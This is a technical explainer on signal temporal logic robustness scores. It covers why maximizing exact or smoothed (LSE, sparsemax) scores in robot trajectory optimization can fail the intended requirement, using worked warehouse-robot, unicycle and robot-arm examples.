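# Why maximizing STL robustness need not satisfy the intended requirement

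## What STL robustness measures and what a positive score guarantees

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or the voltage in a circuit. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* by adding numerical conditions to metric temporal logic, an older logic for events with deadlines. In a typical electronics example from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, the absolute value of a signal must stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, that value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

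A trajectory, meaning the values of a system's quantities over time, either satisfies an STL formula or violates it. STL also assigns the trajectory a number, its robustness ρ (rho), which is positive for satisfaction, negative for violation, and larger when the trajectory satisfies the formula by a wider margin. Engineers design controllers by having a solver search for the control inputs whose predicted trajectory has the highest ρ, and they take a high score as a sign that the system will do what they want. A theorem guarantees that a trajectory with positive ρ satisfies the formula, but the rest of that inference depends on assumptions about the solver, the model, the physical machine and the person who wrote the formula.

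### A robot, a zone and a deadline

Suppose the owners of a warehouse robot want it to stay out of a circular zone where people work and to reach a loading bay within five seconds. This is the intended requirement. With distances in metres, the robot starts at (0, 0), the zone has radius 1 and centre (3, 0), and the bay has radius 1 and centre (6, 0).

To turn the requirement into a formula, one first needs predicates. A predicate is a basic condition that comes with a function h, nonnegative exactly when the condition holds. Two are enough here:

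- safe: h = (distance from the robot to the zone's centre) − 1
- goal: h = 1 − (distance from the robot to the bay's centre)

The formula is then φ = □[0,5] safe ∧ ◇[0,5] goal. The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", both over the next five seconds, and ∧ means "and". Time intervals count from the moment when the operator is evaluated, so operators can be nested. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) uses a hospital robot that must reach region A between one and two time units after the start and region B within one further unit, while avoiding two regions where people may be.

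### How to compute the score

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies a requirement. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". The second barely satisfies it, and a little noise makes it fail. They defined a score for metric temporal logic that replaces true and false with signed distances. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the score for STL's numerical predicates. The rules below follow Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*. In these rules, μ is any predicate with function h, and x(t) is the state at time t.

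| Formula | Meaning at time t | Score ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ | the condition holds now | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | min{ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)} |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | max{ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)} |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b] |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b] |
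| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds until then | maximum over t′ in [t+a, t+b] of min{ρ(ψ, t′), minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ in [t, t′]} |

The robustness of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' robustness, since every part must hold, while an "or" takes the maximum because one part is enough. "Always" works like an "and" across all the moments it covers, and "eventually" works like an "or" across them. In continuous time, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum. The result is the trajectory's exact robustness, which some solvers replace with a smooth approximation.

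Take a plan for a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, sampled once a second.

| Time (s) | Position | safe | goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.00 | −5.00 |
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.24 | −4.10 |
| 2 | (2.1, 1.2) | 0.50 | −3.08 |
| 3 | (3.5, 1.2) | 0.30 | −1.77 |
| 4 | (4.6, 1.2) | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| 5 | (5.7, 0.4) | 1.73 | 0.50 |

The score for "always safe" is the smallest value in its column, 0.30, and the score for "eventually goal" is the largest value in its column, 0.50. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, so ρ = 0.30.

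The "until" formula safe U[0,5] goal requires the robot to stay out of the zone until it reaches the bay. Each possible arrival time gets the smaller of two values: the goal value at that time and the worst safe value up to then. Arrival at second 5 gives min{0.50, 0.30} = 0.30, while every earlier second gives a negative number because the robot has not arrived yet. The formula's robustness is the maximum of these results, which is again 0.30. Papers differ on whether the safe condition must already hold at the starting moment (Fainekos and Pappas exclude that moment), but the result for this plan is the same either way.

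### What the sign and the size guarantee

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness score ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. Fainekos and Pappas proved this soundness theorem for their logic, and Donzé and colleagues state it for STL. In the hospital robot example from Lindemann and colleagues, a path that enters a forbidden region scores −0.15, a path that barely clears it scores 0.01, and four other paths all score 0.25.

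The theorem does not determine whether a formula is satisfied when ρ = 0. For example, when a robot is on the exact edge of the zone, h = 0, so "safe" is true with score 0, and its negation, "the robot is inside the zone", is false, also with score 0. Fainekos and Pappas trace this to the distance function, which is zero on a boundary whether or not the boundary belongs to the region. Some later papers settle the case by convention. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) counts ρ ≥ 0 as satisfaction, which is correct for sampled formulas without negation but can be wrong for formulas with negation. Requiring a strictly positive score avoids the problem.

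The size of ρ carries a second guarantee. Let the distance between two trajectories be the largest gap between them at any single moment. Fainekos and Pappas prove that, when each predicate function is the signed distance to the edge of its region,

- a trajectory that satisfies φ has 0 ≤ ρ ≤ its distance to the nearest violating trajectory, and
- a trajectory that violates φ has 0 ≥ ρ ≥ −(its distance to the nearest satisfying trajectory).

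So |ρ| never exceeds the distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict. The warehouse predicates are signed distances and the plan scores 0.30, which gives it a margin of 0.30 m. Any trajectory whose six samples each lie less than 0.30 m from the corresponding planned sample also stays out of the zone and reaches the bay.

The guarantee covers only the sampled moments. On the straight line between its positions at seconds 2 and 3, the robot passes 0.2 m from the zone, closer than at any sampled moment. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a result for the samples also holds for the continuous motion. Roughly, the signal must not move farther between samples than the score allows.

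ρ is used as a lower bound because the true distance is usually hard to compute. The true distance depends on the set of all trajectories that satisfy the formula, whereas the algorithm of Donzé and colleagues computes ρ in time proportional to the length of the signal. For a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", with "not" applied at most to single predicates, the bound is exact. With "or" and "eventually", ρ can be smaller than the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and the formula "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal would have to move by 2 to violate the formula, but ρ is 1.

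A loose lower bound errs on the cautious side, so it is harmless for checking a finished trajectory, but maximizing it can favor a less robust controller. Suppose a controller may hold the value in that example at any constant. The score is highest, at 1.5, when the value is 0.5 or −0.5, where a shift of 1.5 violates the formula. Holding the value at 0 scores only 1 but tolerates a shift of almost 2.

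### Choosing the controller with the highest score

*STL-SVPIO* (2026) states the control problem in its usual form. Given a model f that predicts the next state from the current state x and control input u, find the inputs over a horizon of H steps that

- maximize ρ(φ) for the trajectory x(0), …, x(H),
- subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) at every step.

A controller chosen to maximize STL robustness is robustness-optimal. One reason to want such a controller is that a solver needs a graded objective. Under a yes/no verdict, a plan that misses the bay by a centimetre is as bad as one that never leaves the start, so a search that begins among bad plans has no information about which changes would improve them. Donzé and Maler make the same complaint about verdicts in general, since exceeding a threshold slightly and exceeding it hugely both count as violations.

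The other reason is the margin. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness as a measure of how well a planned trajectory withstands unforeseen disturbances. The distance inequality supports this description if someone has established a bound δ on how far the system's signals can deviate from the nominal one. Fainekos and Pappas state that if the nominal signal's robustness exceeds this δ, every signal the system can produce satisfies the formula.

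### From the score to the requirement

To get from "this controller maximizes the score" to "the robot does what its owners want", one needs all of the following:

- Some available control sequence has a positive ρ, and the solver finds such a sequence.
- The number that the solver maximizes has the same sign as ρ. Many solvers work on a smoothed version, which can be positive when ρ is negative.
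- The physical robot follows the planned trajectory closely enough to stay inside the margin.
- The margin measures the closeness that matters. Donzé and Maler's version of the guarantee counts changes in predicate values at matching moments, so a predicate in squared metres, or a robot that runs late, changes what a margin of 0.30 is worth.
- The formula expresses what its authors meant.
- The formula omits nothing that the owners value, such as a smooth ride or a low energy bill.

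The soundness theorem guarantees only that a trajectory with a positive exact score satisfies the formula used to score it. It does not guarantee that a solver can find such a trajectory, which depends on the task and the solver. The distance inequality extends the guarantee to neighbouring trajectories, but whether the physical robot's path is one of them depends on its motors, its sensors and the people around it. Ilyes and colleagues use a planner that treats the surroundings as static each time it plans, so they claim no safety guarantee for the robot in operation.

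Neither theorem involves the intended requirement, so both still hold if an engineer enters (0, 6) as the position of a bay at (6, 0) and the robot drives to the wrong corner.

### When the best score is negative

The highest achievable robustness score can be small. In an example from Ilyes and colleagues, a robot starts in the narrow gap between two obstacles, and its starting position alone caps the score of every possible plan at 0.1.

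The maximum robustness can also be negative. If the warehouse robot carries a heavy load that cuts its top speed to 0.8 m/s and nothing else changes, it covers at most 4 m in five seconds. The bay's centre is 6 m away, so the robot is never less than 2 m from it. The goal predicate, and therefore ρ, is at most −1 whatever the controller does.

The only trajectory that scores −1 is a straight line towards the bay at full speed, which runs through the zone where people work. The robot is 0.4 m inside the zone's edge at second 3 and 0.8 m inside at second 4, and it crosses the centre in between. Entering the zone doesn't lower the score, because the minimum of −0.8 for safety and −1 for the deadline is −1. The shortest detour around the zone leaves the robot about 2.34 m from the bay's centre and scores about −1.34. So the controller that maximizes robustness breaks the safety rule and misses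 the deadline, while one that took the detour would score lower but only be late, which most owners would surely prefer.

The score is negative and the formula is false, which is consistent with the soundness theorem. The mistake is acting on the maximizer without checking the sign of the maximum, which takes no extra work. A designer can also require a minimum score, say ρ ≥ 0.1, as a constraint. If no plan meets it, a solver that can prove this will report it. The robot then has no plan, so someone must have decided beforehand what it does instead.

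A solver can miss a good solution to a task. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) attributes this to the minima and maxima in ρ, which make the objective non-smooth and non-convex even when every predicate is simple. Suppose a gradient method plans a path for the unloaded robot, whose top speed is 1.5 m/s, starting from evenly spaced points on the straight line to the bay. Two samples fall inside the zone, and the score is −0.4. The gradient at each of these samples points directly away from the zone's centre, which is along the line, so the method never moves them sideways. It pushes them apart until it reaches the speed limit, at a score of −0.25, although the detour in the table above scores 0.30. Shifting the initial guess slightly sideways fixes this case. With many obstacles there may be no such obvious shift, so Ilyes and colleagues claim satisfaction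 only if the solver's local optimum has a positive score.

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that encodes the formula's logic in yes/no variables, as the dominant approach today. According to Ilyes and colleagues, this approach is complete (it finds a satisfying plan if one exists), but it requires linear dynamics and linear predicates, and it scales poorly because the formula adds new variables at every time step. Sampling-based planners accept any formula, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that they generally offer only probabilistic completeness, which means that the chance of finding an existing solution approaches one as the number of samples grows, but no finite run is guaranteed to find one.

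## When an approximate score is positive on a violating trajectory

Many solvers improve a plan in steps by following the gradient of its score, the direction in which small changes to the control inputs raise the score fastest. They work best when the gradient changes gradually, but the gradient of exact robustness jumps. Suppose the two samples of the warehouse robot's plan that lie nearest the zone have clearances of 0.30 m and 0.31 m. The minimum depends only on the first, so only the first affects the gradient. After the solver's next step, the first clearance may be 0.32 m, and then only the second affects the gradient. A solver can alternate between the two for a long time.

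A common remedy is to replace every minimum and maximum in ρ with a smooth function. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, trace one widely used choice, log-sum-exp (LSE), to work by Pant, Abbas and Mangharam. For values a₁, …, aₘ and a parameter β > 0,

- smooth maximum = (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ))
- smooth minimum = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ))

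Exponentials exaggerate differences, so the largest value dominates the first sum and the smallest dominates the second. A larger β strengthens this effect. Using these functions throughout the calculation gives a smoothed robustness, ρ̃. The soundness theorem applies to ρ but not to ρ̃, and the two can have opposite signs.

### How large the error is and which way it goes

If M is the largest of the m values, the first sum is at least e^(βM), because that is one of its terms, and at most m·e^(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

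M ≤ smooth maximum ≤ M + ln(m)/β.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the smooth minimum lies below the true minimum, by at most ln(m)/β. The error is largest when all the values are equal, and it nearly vanishes when one value stands out. By a bound that Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, derive, the maximum of 100 values with β = 100 is off by less than 0.00005 if the largest value leads the next by 0.1. (Anyone who checks the formulas in the literature should know that one equation in that paper has a stray minus sign in the LSE maximum, though its table of operators is correct.)

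Equal values are common in practice because robots spend time waiting in place. Suppose the warehouse robot must enter the bay at some point during a window of 100 samples, but stays parked 2 cm short of the edge throughout. All 100 values of the goal predicate are −0.02, so ρ = −0.02 and the robot has failed. With β = 100, the smooth maximum is −0.02 + ln(100)/100 ≈ −0.02 + 0.046 = +0.026, which wrongly indicates success. The error falls to 0.02 when β = ln(100)/0.02 ≈ 230, and the score is negative for any larger β.

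Smoothed minima err the other way and come out too low. If the robot keeps 2 cm outside the zone at all 100 samples, "always safe" has ρ = +0.02 but a smoothed score of about −0.026. So a formula built only from "and" and "always", with "not" applied at most to single predicates, never has a smoothed LSE score above its exact one. A violating trajectory can get a positive score only if the calculation takes a maximum, which it does for "or", "eventually" and "until". A "not" in front of an "always" amounts to an "eventually", so negations have to be moved inward before checking for these operators. For the warehouse formula □[0,5] safe ∧ ◇[0,5] goal, plain LSE can therefore accept a plan that stops short of the bay but can't accept one with a sample inside the zone.

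### What the error does to a maximizer

A score with the wrong sign misleads anyone who uses the sign to check whether a trajectory satisfies the requirement. But a controller that maximizes the score only compares trajectories, so an error that raised every score equally would not change its choice. The effect on that choice depends on how much the error varies between trajectories.

Suppose that ρ − ρ̃ lies between two numbers L and U for every trajectory. Let x* be the trajectory with the highest exact robustness, ρ*, and let x̂ be the one with the highest smoothed score. Then

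1. ρ(x̂) ≥ ρ̃(x̂) + L, by the definition of L;
2. ρ̃(x̂) ≥ ρ̃(x*), because x̂ maximizes ρ̃;
3. ρ̃(x*) ≥ ρ* − U, by the definition of U.

Together these give ρ(x̂) ≥ ρ* − (U − L). The maximizer of the smoothed score therefore satisfies the formula whenever the best attainable margin exceeds U − L, and can violate it only in tasks where that margin is small.

On such tasks the solver can choose a violating plan over a satisfying one. Suppose the robot has just two plans for the 100-sample window. It can park 2 cm short of the bay throughout, or it can enter the bay by 1 cm at a single sample and stay at least 10 cm outside at all the others. The visit satisfies the formula with ρ = 0.01. With β = 100 its smoothed score is also about 0.01, because the other samples add almost nothing, while the parked plan scores 0.026, so the solver picks the parked plan. Here L = −0.046 and U = 0, so the inequality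 guarantees only that the chosen plan has a robustness of at least −0.036. Raising β above about 154 makes the solver pick the visit instead.

For a longer formula, Welikala and colleagues compute L and U from the inside out, starting with zero error at the predicates. At each LSE minimum over m values, the new L is the smallest L among the parts, and the new U is the largest U among the parts plus ln(m)/β. At each LSE maximum, the new L is the smallest L minus ln(m)/β, and the new U is the largest U. The warehouse formula has six samples, so the interval is [0, ln(6)/β] for "always safe" and [−ln(6)/β, 0] for "eventually goal". Joining them with "and" gives [−ln(6)/β, ln(6)/β + ln(2)/β], whose width is about 4.28/β. This width is less than 0.30 for any β above 14.3. Since a plan with ρ = 0.30 exists, any such β guarantees that the plan with the highest smoothed score satisfies the formula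 at the sampled moments.

The guarantee is often absent in published experiments. Welikala and colleagues gave a simulated robot four tasks with obstacles and deadlines, and maximized a smoothed score minus a small control cost, 50 times per task from random starting points. With plain LSE at β = 3, the interval widths were between 2.6 and 2.9, too wide to guarantee satisfaction when the average exact robustness of the results was only between 0.18 and 0.52. The average smoothed scores were negative even though the average exact robustness was positive on all four tasks, so the error mostly made satisfying plans look like violations. At smaller values of β, plain LSE sometimes failed to find a satisfying plan.

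Gilpin and colleagues report a worse result. They had a simulated wheeled robot avoid an obstacle, visit one of two targets and reach a goal within 11 time steps, starting from random positions and random controls. Maximizing plain LSE gave an average exact robustness of −0.120, compared with 0.174 for a sound measure they developed. They used a parameter of 1 for their measure and don't state the value for LSE. If it was also 1, LSE could overrate a single "eventually" by up to ln(11) ≈ 2.4, which would easily account for the failures. But the solver could also have got stuck at poor local maxima, and we can't distinguish the two causes from this test.

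The inequality's second step assumes that the solver found the global maximum of the smoothed score, but gradient methods can stop at a local maximum. The first step holds for any trajectory, so a smoothed score above −L always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. For the parked robot, that threshold is 0.046.

Solvers that stop early are more exposed to this error. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) uses a three-stage procedure whose first stage climbs the plain LSE score from a random start and stops as soon as the score is positive. The paper takes the result to satisfy the formula, and the second stage relies on this because it maximizes a different score, which has almost no gradient on violating trajectories. But a trajectory whose LSE score is just above zero can still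 violate the formula. One of the paper's examples contains an "until" over 61 samples, whose outer maximum alone can add 4.1/β to the score. Stopping at −L instead of zero would prevent this error.

### Why "until" produces ties

A tie can arise by chance, as it did with the parked robot, but the structure of an "until" formula can also create one. Suppose the warehouse robot must stay out of the zone until it is in the bay, and must be in the bay at some moment between seconds 4 and 5. Each possible arrival time gets the smaller of two values: the bay value at that time and the lowest safety value up to then. The score is again the maximum over these times.

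Suppose the robot cuts 1 cm into the zone at second 3 and then stays in the bay for the whole window. Because it entered the zone before the window opened, every possible arrival time scores −0.01. The smooth maximum's error is largest when all its inputs are equal, as they are here.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, prove a general version. Let the exact value of an "until" be −δ, let n arrival times attain it, and let the smooth minimum underrate each of them by at most e. Then the smoothed value is at least

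−δ − e + ln(n)/β.

The smooth maximum is nondecreasing in each input, and n of its inputs are at least −δ − e, so the bound follows from the LSE formula. The sign is wrong whenever δ + e < ln(n)/β. If an engineer sets β so that the worst-case error of the maximum is ε, and all the arrival times tie, the smoothed "until" is positive for every violation shallower than ε − e. Even a safety condition can therefore appear satisfied when it isn't, because "until" places it inside a maximum.

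Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must hold before the window opens. Gilpin et al. and Welikala et al. apply it only from the start of the window, so under their definitions an earlier trespass doesn't violate the formula. The complete tie then occurs when the trespass falls on the window's first sample.

### A wheeled robot and a robot arm

Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated unicycle, a standard model of a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but can't slide sideways. It had to stay out of a red disk until it was in a green one during a two-second window, then reach a blue disk and stay there for two seconds. It also had to avoid an obstacle and stay inside a 10 m square. They first scored a fixed trajectory that cuts up to 0.015 m into the red disk, waits just outside it, and is in the green disk throughout the window. The trajectory's exact robustness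 is −0.015.

They compared plain LSE with two sound scores. The sound LSE score subtracts the worst-case error, ln(m)/β, from each smooth maximum. The other score uses a new pair of approximations based on sparsemax. All three had the same worst-case error of 0.1 meters at each minimum or maximum. Plain LSE gave the violating trajectory a score of +0.024 because all 21 samples in the window tied, so the smooth maximum added 0.1, while the smooth minimum subtracted only about 0.06.

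Damera and colleagues then gave each score to a solver, starting from the violating trajectory. The solver minimized control effort rather than maximizing robustness, subject to the constraint that the smoothed score be at least c.

| Score | Value on the violating trajectory (exact: −0.015) | Exact ρ of the returned trajectory, c = 0 | Exact ρ of the returned trajectory, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
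| Plain LSE | +0.024 | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| Sound LSE | −0.076 | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.087 | 0.248 |

With c = 0, every plain LSE constraint held on a trajectory that cuts 5.8 cm into the red disk, deeper than the solver's initial trajectory. A shorter path around the disk takes less effort, so a solver that minimizes effort moves the trajectory to the edge of what the constraint allows. If the constraint is too lenient by a few centimetres, the trajectory ends up that far inside the disk.

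A solver that maximizes robustness moves away from that edge, and the inequality for maximizers shows how much this helps. For the "until" part of the task, L = −0.1 and U = 0.1, and Damera and colleagues also describe a trajectory that passes the red disk with 0.3 m to spare. If the solver had found the true maximum of the plain LSE score for that part, the resulting trajectory would have had an exact robustness of at least 0.1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using plain LSE as a constraint, but it provides little evidence about maximizing it. The two uses often occur together, though. A designer who maximizes robustness may also require a minimum score as a safeguard, which has the same weakness if it uses plain LSE. With c = 0.2, plain LSE returned a trajectory that satisfied the formula by a margin of only 0.146.

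The second test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that shares a table with a person. The arm must stay out of the space reserved for the person's reach until it has picked up a part. On four initial trajectories, its hand overshoots 1 cm into that space for about a third of a second, and the arm then waits at the pick-up position until the window ends. Each predicate is a margin divided by its threshold, so a 1 cm overshoot corresponds to −0.050. All 51 samples in the window tied, and the median plain LSE score was +0.023. The sound LSE gave −0.177 and sparsemax gave −0.220.

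Damera and colleagues also ran the effort-minimizing solver on the arm for 100 updates, with c = 0 and 16 pairs of pick-up and handover positions. On a 40-second task that began with a 2 cm overshoot, the median exact robustness under plain LSE was −0.0005 and the worst was −0.15. Under the sound LSE and sparsemax, the medians were 0.083 and 0.166, and every result was positive.

### Repairs and what they cost

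The easiest safeguard is to compute the exact robustness of the trajectory the solver returns. This catches every wrong sign at the sampled moments but does not correct the trajectory. In the unicycle example, the check would return −0.058, and the engineer would have to solve the problem again with different settings.

Raising β shrinks the error everywhere, but it brings back the abrupt gradient changes that smoothing was meant to remove. The LSE gradient can change at a rate of up to β/2, and as β grows, the smooth functions approach the exact minimum and maximum, whose gradients jump. A large β can also cause numerical overflow. With β = 230, a value of 4 produces e^920, and double-precision arithmetic overflows at about e^709. Subtracting the largest exponent before computing the exponentials avoids this.

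Subtracting ln(m)/β from each smooth maximum, as the sound LSE does, makes the score a lower bound on ρ without changing β, so a positive value guarantees satisfaction. But the score also rejects some satisfying plans. On the arm's initial trajectories, the sound LSE lay about 0.13 below the exact value, and a plan with the same error and a true margin of 0.10 would fail the constraint. If every satisfying plan has a margin that small, the solver finds no plan.

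This repair may not change which trajectory a maximizer picks. When the formula is a single "eventually" over predicates, the correction lowers every trajectory's score by the same constant. In the example with two plans, it lowers the parked plan from 0.026 to −0.02 and the brief visit from 0.01 to −0.036. The parked plan's score no longer falsely indicates satisfaction, but the solver still picks that plan over the brief visit, which satisfies the formula.

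Gilpin and colleagues keep the LSE minimum and replace the maximum with a weighted average,

(a₁e^(ka₁) + … + aₘe^(kaₘ)) / (e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)),

in which larger values have larger weights. An average can't exceed the largest value, so this function never overrates a maximum. Soundness for whole formulas follows by working outwards from the predicates. If the smoothed values of the parts are at most their exact values, then the weighted average is at most the maximum of the smoothed values, which is at most the exact maximum. With k = 100, the measure gives the parked plan −0.02 and the brief visit about +0.01, so here it leads to the right choice.

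In simulations by Gilpin and colleagues, k = 10 for both operators was enough to find a path through a narrow tunnel between obstacles. With k = 2, in a more open scene, the robot took extra steps inside the target and goal regions, which they regard as added protection against disturbances. They warn that an overly conservative score can prevent the optimizer from finding the only path through a passage.

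The weighted average lies at most ln(m)/k below the true maximum, because it equals the LSE maximum with parameter k minus 1/k times the entropy of the weights, and that entropy is at most ln(m). But the weighted average can fall when one of the values rises. With k = 1, the weighted average of 0 and −3 is about −0.14, and raising −3 to −2 lowers it to about −0.24. A solver that follows this gradient may move the robot away from the goal at the times when its value is lower. With this measure at k = 3, Welikala and colleagues found an average exact robustness of −1.345 on one of their four tasks. The average smoothed score was even lower, so this doesn't contradict soundness, which guarantees only that a trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula.

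### Long waits and the gradient

Even a sound score can guide a solver poorly. The LSE minimum gives each sample a share of the gradient proportional to e^(−βa), where a is the sample's value. Suppose k samples violate a condition by the same amount, and N other samples lie higher by a gap Δ. The violating samples together receive

k / (k + N·e^(−βΔ)).

Each waiting sample contributes a small share of the gradient, but a long wait contains thousands of samples. For the arm, with a worst-case error of 0.2 at each minimum or maximum, the share from samples inside the reserved space fell from 0.216 on a 10-second task to 0.036 on an 80-second one. Most of the gradient then came from moments when the arm was doing nothing wrong. The shares are the same for plain and sound LSE, because sound LSE only subtracts a constant, which doesn't change the gradient.

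If the worst-case error is smaller than the gap, the share of violating samples tends to 1 as the wait grows, so a large enough β fixes the problem. But the gap depends on the trajectory, and nobody knows it when choosing β.

Sparsemax deals with this by giving most samples no share at all. To approximate the maximum of z₁, …, zₘ, one chooses nonnegative weights p₁, …, pₘ that sum to 1 and maximize

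p₁z₁ + … + pₘzₘ − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²).

Without the last term, all the weight would go to the largest value and the result would be the exact maximum. The penalty spreads some weight over values that are nearly as large. The solution gives each value zᵢ above a cutoff θ a weight of (zᵢ − θ)/γ and gives values below θ a weight of exactly zero. Adding γ/(2m) to the result gives a smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one and lies less than γ/2 below it, however many samples there are. For a minimum, one negates the values, applies the same operation, reverses the sign and subtracts γ/2.

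For the values −0.02, −0.05 and −0.5 with γ = 0.1, the cutoff is −0.085, the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, and the approximate maximum is about −0.041. The third sample has no influence, and adding a thousand more like it would not change the result. Damera and colleagues prove that k violating samples separated from all the others by a gap Δ receive at least a kΔ/γ share of the gradient, or all of it if kΔ/γ exceeds 1, however long the wait. For the arm, the share was 1.000 at both 10 and 80 seconds.

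This made the solver faster. Starting from the 1 cm overshoot, the solver with sparsemax first reached a satisfying trajectory after a median of one update at every task length. With the sound LSE, the median was 4.5 updates on the 10-second task, 10 on the 20-second task and 17 on the 40-second task. The solver's own test requires the smoothed score to reach zero, and by that test the difference was smaller, with medians of 10 to 20 updates for sparsemax and 12.5 to 29 for the sound LSE. Damera and colleagues claim the advantage only for first-order solvers, which use the gradient but no second derivatives.

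Sparsemax also rejects more plans than the sound LSE with the same worst-case error. Its value on the arm's initial trajectories was 0.17 too low, compared with 0.13 for the LSE, and on the 40-second task 3 of 32 runs never met the constraint. A sample beyond the cutoff has no effect on the gradient, so the solver can't use the gradient to detect that the sample is about to become critical. In the two-plan example, with the same worst-case error of 0.046, sparsemax scores the parked plan −0.02 and the brief visit −0.036, so the solver again picks the parked plan.

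### Why a smooth score can't be exact

All the sound scores described so far underrate some satisfying trajectories. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, prove a result that explains why. Let A(ρ₁, ρ₂) be any rule for scoring "φ₁ and φ₂" from the scores of its two parts. Three properties seem desirable:

- The rule is sound, so A is positive only if both parts hold.
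- It is idempotent, meaning that A(ρ, ρ) = ρ. Saying the same thing twice doesn't change the score.
- It is smooth, so its gradient exists and is continuous everywhere.

No rule has all three. Varnai and Dimarogonas use a stricter definition of soundness, in which the score is nonnegative exactly when the formula holds, but their argument also works for the one-way definition:

1. If ρ₁ is negative, the first part fails, so A(ρ₁, ρ₂) ≤ 0 for every ρ₂. Letting ρ₁ rise to zero gives A(0, ρ₂) ≤ 0, because A is continuous.
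2. Idempotence gives A(0, 0) = 0. So as ρ₂ increases from zero with ρ₁ = 0, A starts at zero and doesn't become positive. Its derivative with respect to ρ₂ at (0, 0) is therefore at most zero.
3. By the same argument with the parts exchanged, the derivative with respect to ρ₁ at (0, 0) is at most zero.
4. For a smooth function, the rate of change when both scores rise together is the sum of these two derivatives, so it is at most zero.
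5. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which rises at a rate of 1. This is a contradiction.

The exact minimum and its approximations each lack one of the properties. The exact minimum is sound and idempotent but not smooth where the two scores are equal. The LSE and sparsemax minima are sound and smooth but not idempotent, since they combine two equal scores ρ into ρ − ln(2)/β and ρ − γ/4, respectively. A weighted average that favors small values is smooth and idempotent but not sound. With a parameter of 1, it combines the scores −0.1 and 1 into a positive score of about 0.17, even though one part fails.

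Welikala and colleagues paired that unsound average with the LSE maximum to make a score that is never below the exact robustness. A positive score therefore does not prove that the trajectory satisfies the formula, even for an "always" formula. In their comparison at k = 3, however, searching with this score led to the highest average exact robustness on all four tasks, ahead of the sound measure. When they used its solutions as starting points for plain LSE, the average exact robustness rose by 46% on one task and by less than 2% on the other three.

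Engineers can keep soundness and idempotence by accepting slightly less smoothness. Varnai and Dimarogonas require a continuous gradient only where a single part has the lowest score, and they construct a rule that meets this weaker condition. The gradient can still jump where parts tie for the lowest score, so a gradient solver may still have the original difficulty there.

### Keeping the sign and keeping the margin

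A sound score need not indicate the size of the margin. For example, 10ρ is a sound score, but a value of 0.2 means a true margin of only 0.02. To preserve a margin, a score needs the stronger property ρ̃ ≤ ρ on every trajectory, so that ρ̃ ≥ 0.2 implies ρ ≥ 0.2. The sound LSE, sparsemax and the measure of Gilpin and colleagues all have this property.

Scores that average over samples generally preserve only the sign of the exact robustness. For example, the unicycle trajectory with 0.3 m of clearance scored 1.69 under one setting of generalized-mean robustness. When Damera and colleagues used the same setting as a constraint with c = 0.2, the returned trajectory had an exact robustness below 0.001.

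A controller that only maximizes benefits from a smoothed score ρ̃ that is positive whenever ρ is positive and negative whenever ρ is negative. If any available trajectory has ρ > 0, the highest smoothed score is positive, so the trajectory that attains it satisfies the formula, however small the attainable margin. A lower bound on ρ guarantees this only when the attainable margin exceeds U − L. However, when a lower bound is at least 0.2, so is the true margin, whereas a score that preserves only the sign gives no such bound on its size.

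## How a single critical moment decides the score

Maximizing exact robustness avoids the errors of smoothing, but exact robustness has its own weakness, which is that it depends on only one predicate at one moment, called the critical point. This is because each minimum or maximum in the formula returns one of its inputs and discards the others. The score is the predicate's value at that moment, with its sign reversed if the formula negates it. In the warehouse robot's plan, the critical point is the safe predicate at second 3, when the robot is 0.30 m from the zone.

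In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) describe two effects. Locality means that the signal's value at one moment determines the score. Masking means that the other parts of the formula add nothing to the score, however well the trajectory satisfies them. Varnai and Dimarogonas call masking "shadowing".

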